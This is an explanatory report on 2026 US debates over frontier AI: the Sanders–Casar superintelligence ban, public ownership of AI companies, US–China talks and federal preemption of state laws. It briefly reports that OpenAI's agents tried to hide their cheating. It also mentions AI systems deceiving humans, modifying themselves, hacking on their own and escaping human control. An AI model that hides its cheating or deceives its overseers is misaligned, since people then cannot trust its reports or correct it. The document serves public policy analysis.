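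Sanders also points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said in past years that they would stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. His office says that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. That claim is too sweeping, because Anthropic has limited which customers can use Mythos, though this is a much smaller step than pausing development.

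### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. The bill would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to develop or deploy superintelligence, and the ban would have no end date.

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which the sponsors say includes overthrowing the federal government. The second test would cover a system that excelled at hacking and biology but fell short of humans at most other tasks.

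The first test is the harder one to apply. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later wording is narrower, but it still doesn't specify which humans a system should be compared with. Today's models write better code and know more law than the average adult, so an official using that standard might conclude that some of them are already close to illegal. They would be much further from illegal if the official compared them with the best specialist in each field.

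Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) similarly objects that AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. Casar has said that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating, so it would be hard to argue that current models never deceive anyone. The objection is fair, but a company might be able to keep a model by removing its dangerous abilities under the new regulator's supervision. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

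#### The pause and the new department

The pause on new development would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. At the same rough prices, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, so the pause would reach well beyond the five or so largest developers.

Stan reports that the pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take years. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of its agencies had joined by the following March, but those agencies already existed. The AI department would have to hire many of its experts from the companies subject to the pause. The president would nominate its secretary, and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee.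 Trump could pick someone who would quickly write weak rules to end the pause, while a Democratic Senate could prolong it by refusing to confirm anyone.

Afterwards, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, the company would also have to submit a plan before it began developing a model and get final approval before releasing the model to the public. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or shut it down. Under this full licensing system, the department could block a release by not responding, which the NSA could not do under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill.

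The sponsors compare their proposed penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could lose its authorization to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," and forfeit intellectual property and other assets. The threat of prison matters because even a large fine might look affordable to a company that expected superintelligence to earn it trillions of dollars.

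### Who supports a ban

Few members of Congress have gone as far as the two sponsors. Common Dreams reported that Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence after Meta's chief AI officer warned that "superintelligence is arriving." She said action could not wait until 2027. Khanna's plan, which would temporarily ban self-improving models, comes close.

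Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would pause. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Scholz, who was not speaking for his employer, called an "existential catastrophe" the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support is informative because they could lose their jobs in a pause, but the views of a few employees don't show what most of their colleagues think.

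Outside groups disagree about how much to ask for. In December a new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, the Associated Press reported. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that it preferred "a more measured approach."

### The alliance of left and right

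In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be built safely, and strong public support for building it. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it. So did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hinton and many other AI researchers also signed.

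The Statement was easier to support than the Sanders–Casar bill. It set conditions for lifting the prohibition, while the bill's ban is permanent, and it did not mention a new department, a compute threshold or prison. A conservative could therefore sign the Statement and oppose the bill. The Blaze's *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?* (2026) suggests that the bill might please critics of AI but end up as "bloated leftism." Both sponsors caucus with the Democrats, so the bill is not bipartisan when judged by votes or cosponsors.

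Republicans in Congress have proposed narrower limits. Kennedy's shutdown measure would have needed the whole Senate's support to advance, the Associated Press reported. Marsha Blackburn's draft would create an Energy Department program, much like Hawley and Blumenthal's, to study how likely harmful incidents are, including loss of control, according to a summary from her office. The sponsors take the danger seriously, but none of their proposals would ban superintelligence.

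#### Different reasons for stopping

One concern Sanders and Bannon share is job loss. Sanders has warned of massive job losses, citing predictions by Elon Musk and Bill Gates, The Independent reported. Bannon has warned that AI will wipe out entry-level work for young people. A superintelligence that followed every instruction would still put people out of work, so solving the control problem would not satisfy someone worried mainly about jobs. Taxes or public stakes in AI companies, which Sanders has also proposed, might help with lost income without slowing the technology.

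Religious conservatives tend to object to the very goal of building superintelligence. In September 2025 Hawley told a conservative conference that America's founding ideals could not coexist with transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to outgrow human limits. Bannon's program, *War Room*, has attacked transhumanism for years. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, urged Trump to develop AI tools that cure diseases, but not uncontrollable machines that are smarter than people. Their position is close to the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence but not to the pause, which would also stop work on some of those tools.

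The two sides probably agree most in their distrust of the technology companies. Sanders calls the companies' owners "oligarchs," and Bannon has long attacked them too. Axios reported that the two sides also both oppose data centers. Sanders's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop construction of new ones until Congress passed safeguards. That could attract people who have never thought about extinction but don't want a noisy data center nearby.

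These reasons all support slowing down, but they imply different conditions for lifting a ban. Someone who fears extinction might support lifting it after a breakthrough in safety research, but that breakthrough would not address the concerns of a worker or a pastor. The allies also differ on China. Sanders wants a treaty with Beijing, but Bannon has spent years calling for the downfall of the Chinese Communist Party and would have trouble trusting its promises.

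### Whether China would stop too

The main objection is that China would continue while American companies waited. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) argued that the moratorium in Sanders's data center bill would give rivals "a dangerous advantage." The objection is stronger against the newer bill, because the American pause would begin at once, while the AI department and the State Department were still seeking international agreements. If the United States led by six months and China kept its pace, a one-year pause would leave American companies six months behind.

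Supporters can reply that stopping the leading country would give everyone more time, since that country is most likely to build superintelligence first. That is true, but the delay from a pause by one country would last no longer than its lead. Chip controls could extend that lead somewhat. The bill would make export controls part of a worldwide effort to prevent superintelligence, and Sanders's data center bill would go further by barring advanced chip exports to any country, including American allies, that lacks adequate AI safeguards.

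Some of the companies would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. Amodei made a similar statement in February. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Congress could meet that objection by starting the pause only when China accepted one, but China could then keep American development going by refusing.

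#### Verification

Sanders compares the problem to nuclear arms control. He told the Associated Press that "Ronald Reagan, arch-conservative, was smart enough" to negotiate with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty eliminated a class of missiles and let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases. Supporters of the race can draw a different lesson, since Reagan signed the treaty after a large American arms buildup. Both governments also knew what a nuclear missile did, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence and Beijing may not believe it is dangerous.

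Inspectors would find computers more easily than a forbidden model, which someone can copy onto a few hard drives. A training run of 10^25 operations would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips about a month and use roughly 14 megawatts of power. A government could hide that inside an ordinary data center. A run 100 times larger would occupy 100,000 of the chips for almost ten months and draw about 140 megawatts, much harder to conceal from satellites and people who study power grids. A treaty could police the largest training runs fairly well, but not every run above the bill's threshold. As engineers learned to do more with less computing power, smaller runs would become worth hiding.

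Chip tracking like that in the Chip Security Act would help inspectors count American chips in China, but not the ones Huawei makes. China would also expect to inspect American data centers, where companies keep their trade secrets and the Pentagon runs some of its software. Supporters of a treaty seldom discuss these inspections, which might be harder to get through Congress than a pause.

China has its own reasons to agree. The Chinese Communist Party censors chatbots and has little to gain from a system it can't control. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither country gave up much, and the agreement included no inspections. Giving up superintelligence would also mean giving up part of China's ambition, set out in a 2017 national plan, to lead the world in AI by 2030.

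### The talks with Beijing

Before Xi's state visit in late September 2026, several Democrats called for negotiations with China. Chris Van Hollen wanted an urgent dialogue on safety guardrails and testing, Hindustan Times reported. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, wanted an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards," and Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on a ban. Steinhauser had asked for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal in an opinion piece earlier that month, according to Roll Call. Trump told the UN that week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

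On September 25 the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. In a statement on September 26, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not necessarily mean that the two governments are discussing Sanders's subject.

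An incident channel could still be useful. If an American model broke into a Chinese bank on its own, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the channel would help only after something had gone wrong, and agreeing to talk is a much smaller commitment than accepting the inspections Khanna requested.

The Nvidia affair then made concessions to China harder to defend in Congress. Chip controls may give the United States something to trade for inspections. But the AI OVERWATCH Act would write some of those controls into law, and Trump could not offer to lift those without going back to Congress.

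A formal treaty would also need votes from two-thirds of the senators present. Trump could make a less formal agreement alone, but a later president could easily abandon it, as Trump did with Biden's executive order. Khanna may have more influence from January, when he will be in line to lead the China committee if the House renews it. The committee has mostly pressed for tougher controls under Moolenaar, but Khanna could use its hearings to ask what China would let inspectors see.

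## The case for government ownership or a government-run AI project

Sanders and Casar would stop companies from building superintelligence. Other proposals would let development continue but put the government in charge, or give the public a share of the companies. Some supporters think private companies can't keep a decisive technology from China, so the state must lead. Others think companies built AI from the public's work and are now putting the public at risk, so the public should own a share. Few in either group want the government to own everything.

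### The security argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the security argument in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies, which might make a decade's progress in a year. A country only months ahead when this began could reach superintelligence first and build weapons its rivals couldn't counter.

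A spy could erase that lead by copying the model's weights. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up roughly a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Aschenbrenner argued that AI laboratories had the security of ordinary start-ups, and that stopping a foreign intelligence service would take vetted staff, isolated data centers and government help. In March 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing hundreds of files on the company's AI hardware while secretly working with Chinese companies.

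Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would start its own AI project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading researchers working in secure facilities under a government chain of command. He thought the AI companies might join through defense contracts or a joint venture and end up with a relationship to the Pentagon like Lockheed Martin's. He did not expect officials to seize the companies.

That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose members are chosen by congressional leaders of both parties, similarly recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. The commission defined this as AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The Pentagon would also give the industry's supplies its highest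 priority rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others.

The commission's comparison with the Manhattan Project is misleading on ownership. The government owned the project's plants and hired companies such as DuPont to run them, whereas the commission's program would pay companies that kept their own data centers. A government that took over frontier AI would have to replace private investment or persuade investors to keep paying for something they no longer controlled. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, and Google's parent company now spends more than twice that on equipment and buildings in a single year.

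Government secrecy also has a mixed record. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb during the Manhattan Project. Tighter security would also make a government-run AI project lose some of its researchers, since security clearances generally require American citizenship. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 slightly more of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China than in the United States.

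Congress could get much of the protection without a takeover. Defense contractors already follow federal rules on clearances and classified data, and similar rules could apply to any company training a frontier model. But these rules would not address Aschenbrenner's other concern, that the head of a company that controlled superintelligence might have more military power than most governments without having been elected. Altman has also said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project," according to *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, a Slashdot post by destinyland. Futurism reported that he thought nationalization unlikely "on the current trajectory."

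Trump has invoked the Manhattan Project, but he has not adopted the plan for the government to build frontier AI itself. The Genesis Mission, which he launched in November 2025, has the Energy Department combine its supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to speed up research. The government runs the project, but its purpose is scientific discovery, and it leaves private companies to compete to build the most capable general models.

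### The argument that the public should own a share

Sanders argues that the public should share in the proceeds of AI because its work made the technology valuable. Developers trained their models on "our books, songs, artwork, journalism, computer code," he wrote, mostly without permission or payment (Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*). He also thinks that people who might lose their jobs or their lives to AI should have votes in the companies building it. Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, similarly argued in Zeteo in October 2026 that the public should own what it has paid for and is endangered by.

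The claim about training data is a good reason for companies to pay something, but it doesn't show that they owe half their stock or who should receive the payment. Under Sanders's plan, a novelist whose books trained a model would get the same amount as someone who has written nothing. The argument from danger supports giving the public a say, which Congress could also do through mandatory testing or licensing.

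Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, and put the shares in a public fund (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The tax would apply once a company reached $200 million a year in AI sales (Newsday, 2026). A start-up approaching that figure would have a strong reason to stop growing, move abroad or split up.

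A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With half of a company's votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority of shareholders. It could probably also win most votes it called, because many small shareholders never vote. Private owners would keep the other half of the stock, and managers would still run the company day to day.

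Companies such as Google and Meta would have to separate their AI businesses from their other operations so that the public got a share of only the AI business. This would be hard at a company that uses the same models in its search engine, advertising and chatbot. Sanders conceded that a major government stake in a company that does more than AI "is complicated."

Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and says a 5 percent annual payout, or $350 billion, would give every American more than $1,000. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay their other shareholders the same amount, for a total of $700 billion a year, and the leading AI laboratories don't yet make a profit. The fund could sell shares instead, but each sale would reduce its voting power. His office also says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI stocks fell. The government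 would have paid nothing for the shares, but households that had come to rely on the checks would lose income.

Ownership might also weaken Sanders's wider plan. In September he proposed to pause work on the most advanced models, and a pause would cut the value of the fund. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), security researcher Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) object that a stake ties the public to the companies' profits. They suspect that AI companies are open to the idea because the companies expect favorable policies worth more than the stock they give up. They would rather tax the industry's energy use and have governments build public AI models.

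Ezra Klein, a liberal columnist, has also proposed a "public option," an AI model developed by the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), which opposes the idea. The model would compete with ChatGPT and Claude, but their makers would stay wholly private, so the public would gain an alternative without a vote over what OpenAI does.

#### Taking over after a crash

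Some supporters would wait for the market to fall. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if taxpayers rescue the industry when its bubble bursts, they should own it afterwards, unlike in 2008. In August, two months after criticizing the senator's fund, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) similarly proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over the two companies if investors abandoned them. This would be much cheaper than buying them now and would upset fewer shareholders. But a government that waits for a crash gets no say over the models built before then, which is a serious gap if those models are the danger.

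Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of a publicly owned AI industry, and calls for democratic control as well as public ownership.

### How the Intel stake works

The Trump administration's purchase of nearly 10 percent of Intel in August 2025 is the closest precedent for these plans. The government received about 433 million shares for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 each, which was below the market price. Of that money, $5.7 billion came from grants Intel had been awarded but not yet paid under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. The other $3.2 billion came from a program to make secure chips for the military, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). Some accounts give a total of $11.1 billion because they include $2.2 billion in grants Intel had already received.

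The stake made the government Intel's largest shareholder but gave it little power. The government agreed to forgo a board seat and to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Its main concern was that Intel keep control of its chip factories. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* explains that if Intel lost majority control of them, the government could buy another 5 percent of the company. This right would increase the government's stake if Intel sold the factories, but it doesn't let the government forbid the sale.

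When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the administration took a "golden share" that carries no ordinary ownership but lets the government veto plant closures and other major decisions. The government has already used it to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. A single share with a veto can therefore restrain a company more than a passive 10 percent stake.

Trump considers the government's stake in Intel a triumph. He told TIME in September that it had made the government about $60 billion, and he had earlier said he regretted asking for only 10 percent (Shontell, 2026, *An hour in the Oval Office with the CEO-in-Chief, President Trump*). The profit is a reasonable answer to people who thought the government should have asked for nothing in return for its grants. But it is little evidence of whether the government was a good owner, because the government was a passive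 shareholder and didn't run the company.

The Intel deal would be harder to repeat with OpenAI. Officials could convert Intel's pending grants into stock, but OpenAI has no comparable subsidy, so the government would have to buy shares with money from Congress or accept them as a gift.

### Trump's "partnership" and what came of it

On June 5, 2026, four days after the New York Times published Sanders's article, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies for the public's benefit. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg 2026). The Next Web reported that Altman had pitched the idea to the administration in early 2025, before Sanders took it up.

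Trump's aims differ from Sanders's. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes his interest to an eye for profit rather than populism. His advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*. Neither plan, as reported, included a vote on how the companies develop AI.

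In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 percent stake, then worth nearly $43 billion. Altman wanted rivals to put the same share into a fund modeled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. Tom's Hardware reported that no rival had agreed, and the talks were "very preliminary," according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

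TIME asked Trump on September 28 whether he would nationalize the frontier laboratories, and he said no. When asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). *'Maybe I should do it'* (Mint, 2026) reported that by late November he had considered a stake in Nvidia but had not raised it with the company, and thought it was "probably not too late." Nearly six months after the June remarks, the administration had announced no deal with a frontier developer.

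The proposals differ most in what they would leave to private owners.

| Proposal | What the government or public would get | What would stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Command of the leading research | Possibly the companies, as contractors or partners |
| The commission's program | AI development under federal contract | The companies and their data centers |
| Bernie Sanders's fund | Half the stock and votes of large AI companies | The other half and daily management |
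| OpenAI's offer | 5 percent of OpenAI, and perhaps of its rivals | The rest of each company, and probably control |
| Schneier and Nathan Sanders's takeover | OpenAI and Anthropic, if investors reject them | Google, Meta and other developers |
| Klein's public option | A government-developed model | Every existing company |

### Innovation and political favors

Adam Thierer gives the free-market case against nearly all of these plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work, so the country does best when many companies try different ones and investors drop the failures. When the government owns part of the industry, officials have to decide which companies deserve support. Some of today's leading developers were unknown a few years ago, and officials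 choosing which companies to support in 2020 would probably have missed them.

Thierer's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set American airlines' routes and prices. Jimmy Carter put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of the board, and Kahn concluded that it had come to protect the airlines so thoroughly that Congress should abolish it. Kahn was a Democrat, as were many of the people who helped him get the board abolished. Thierer expects AI companies with government partners to spend their time pleasing officials too, and to use their connections to keep out newcomers.

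The R Street Institute essay is most persuasive on speech. A chatbot answers questions about elections, wars and the president, and an official with a vote in the company could press for different answers. It points out that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. The essay is weaker where it treats every form of state involvement as a step toward nationalization, because a passive 5 percent stake with no votes would give officials much less influence over a model than their licensing power already gives them over a television station.

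However, even a passive stake changes the government's incentives. Suppose officials delay an OpenAI model because it can break into power grids, and the delay cuts the company's value by a tenth. At the July valuation, a 5 percent stake would lose about $4 billion. The same fall across the industry would cost Sanders's fund $700 billion. Even if an honest regulator accepted the loss, voters waiting for their checks might object. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI's offer became public days after Washington had delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. The timing lends the concern some support, although nobody has shown a connection.

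A government that owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic could also be tempted to regulate Anthropic's models more strictly. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares this to a referee with a personal stake in one of the teams. Altman's idea of taking the same share from every company would reduce the problem among the large developers, but not for start-ups outside the fund.

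David Sacks objected for a different reason. He fears a "Central Government AI" with power over what people know and do. In remarks that Thierer quotes, he said that nationalization would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward." He also called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

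A state-run industry may not be the better way to beat China. China's government is far more willing than America's to direct its economy, yet the country's leading models come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Supporters of a government project can answer that private companies build models well but protect them poorly, but that supports helping companies with security more directly than it supports replacing them.

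### How China might respond to a Manhattan Project

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, disputes the security argument on security grounds. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt chaired the 2021 national security commission on AI, and Wang later became Meta's chief AI officer, so it is hard to dismiss any of them as indifferent to American strength.

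They argue that an American bid for superintelligence would frighten Beijing because the United States could disarm China if it succeeded, and China would also suffer if Americans lost control of the system. A Chinese leader who believed this would try to stop the project. He might send spies into it, hack the computers training the model, or in an extreme case bomb the data centers. Satellites could easily find a huge government complex in the desert, and its purpose would already be public.

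Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to deter both countries from such a bid, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It depends on each government noticing when the other is getting close, which is harder than spotting a missile launch, and on neither mistaking an ordinary training run for a dangerous one.

The objection applies to any open bid for superintelligence, including one by private companies. If Chinese intelligence thought OpenAI was a few months from a decisive weapon, the company's private ownership would do little to reassure Beijing. A government project would signal hostile intent more clearly, but it would also give Beijing one organization to bargain with instead of five. The objection is therefore much stronger against the commission's wording, "racing to and acquiring" the technology,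 than against a government project set up to control the technology jointly with China.

### One project under one president

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, compared a single Western project with several competing ones in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would end the race between American companies, which could leave more time for safety work, but it might also alarm China into going faster. The effect on theft was also uncertain. A merged project could afford better security and would have fewer sites to guard, but foreign spies would try much harder to get in.

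Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar were more worried about concentrated power. If five companies have similar models, each can expose or outcompete another that misuses its own, and the government can buy from whichever it trusts. Whoever controls a single project has no rival. Advanced AI would also remove an older safeguard, which is that leaders who want to break the law need soldiers, officials and police to cooperate, and some refuse. A leader whose AI systems did the same work could ignore them. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively concluded that merging the projects would be a mistake because it would concentrate power.

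The argument against a government-run project is strong if the project answers only to the president. Congress could reduce the danger by splitting control among agencies, giving courts and both parties access to the project's records, and forbidding domestic use of its AI. These protections would have to hold against a president who commanded the most capable technology in the country. Private companies are not a perfect safeguard either, since executives of a company that pulled far ahead would face much the same temptation to abuse power, with fewer legal duties to the public.

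### Divisions within each party

Trump, Lutnick and Bessent have all considered public stakes in AI, and Vance said the president prefers equity to cash payouts. Other Republicans dislike the idea. Semafor reported that Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called it a "head-scratcher" and that Kennedy raised concerns at a Banking Committee hearing. ArcaMax reported that Republicans were also skeptical of Sanders's bill. Hawley is at least willing to study nationalization. His testing bill with Blumenthal would have officials consider it as a response to superintelligence.

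Few Democrats had joined Sanders by June, when his bill had no official cosponsors, though he told Fortune (2026) that he had discussed it with other senators. Some Democrats have attacked Trump's existing deals, and Lofgren's comparison with the Chinese Communist Party could apply to Sanders's fund as easily as to the Intel deal. House and Senate Democrats have asked for documents on the government's stakes in several mining companies. They worry that the government will favor those companies when it issues permits, and that taxpayers will lose money if the investments fail.

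CBS News reported that the administration made these investments without a vote in Congress, whereas Congress had voted on the 2008 bank rescues. DeHaven expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate the investments in 2027. Democrats who use the hearings to argue that no president should own shares in companies he regulates will find it harder to support a fund that owns half of OpenAI.

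## Whether competition with China requires one national rule instead of state laws

While Congress has debated federal rules for frontier AI, several states have passed their own. The White House wants Congress to preempt state AI laws, which means passing a federal law that overrides them. Trump warned in November 2025 that China would easily catch up if American companies had to follow 50 sets of rules. Opponents of preemption, including many Republicans, answer that Congress has not written a national rule yet, so blocking state laws would leave developers with no rules to follow.

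### The cost of fifty rulebooks

State rules can be hard to follow all at once. Matt Schruers runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. He told a Washington conference in December 2026 that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also warned that small companies might leave states where compliance was too difficult.

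CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and CCIA itself assumed how much faster adoption would be. Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence about the race with China at the frontier, because a hospital that delays buying a scheduling tool doesn't slow the training of OpenAI's next model.

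China has national AI rules, but they are strict. Since 2023, its regulators have required companies to pass a security assessment and register many chatbots before offering them to the public. California and New York require no such approval for frontier models. Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the leaders despite China's requirements. They might be closer without them, but their progress makes it seem unlikely that a few state reporting duties would decide the competition.

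Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, says states acted because Congress didn't. In June 2026 he was one of 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter opposing a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court against state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). AI models also change every few months, so three years is a long time to ban new rules.

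### Votes and orders since 2025

The first attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of them. It was a small part of Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214 in May 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, later said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium.

In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money to fit the rules for budget bills. Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it on July 1, 2025, with only Tillis voting no.

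That total exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to strike the moratorium after his deal with Blackburn had collapsed and he was certain to lose. The vote is good evidence that few senators would publicly defend a freeze on state laws with no federal standard in its place, but much weaker evidence of how they would vote on preemption with real federal rules.

Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana looked for a way to add preemption to the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Negotiators left it out of the final text, so neither chamber voted on it separately.

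Trump then acted alone through Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, which told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband money that remains after they have paid for building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

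The executive order could not cancel any state law because it is not a statute, and the Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state ones. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with an existing federal law or with the Constitution, for instance by burdening trade between states. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this objection to each of the administration's moves.

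On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The Associated Press summarized it as asking Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of those aims would require a developer to check whether its model can help someone build a weapon. A member of Congress worried about frontier AI who supported the framework would therefore have given up state laws on the subject and received little in return.

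The Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 in July to seek comments on a proposed statement that would treat a state law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

The administration has had some success without winning in court. Colorado's 2024 law dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any judge had ruled. Colorado had already postponed the original law once, so the lawsuits may only have sped up its replacement.

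The White House put more direct pressure on Utah. Fiefia's bill would have made the largest frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate. That June, Fiefia beat the sitting Republican state senator in the primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. Many things affect local races, but defying the White House evidently did not keep him from winning the nomination.

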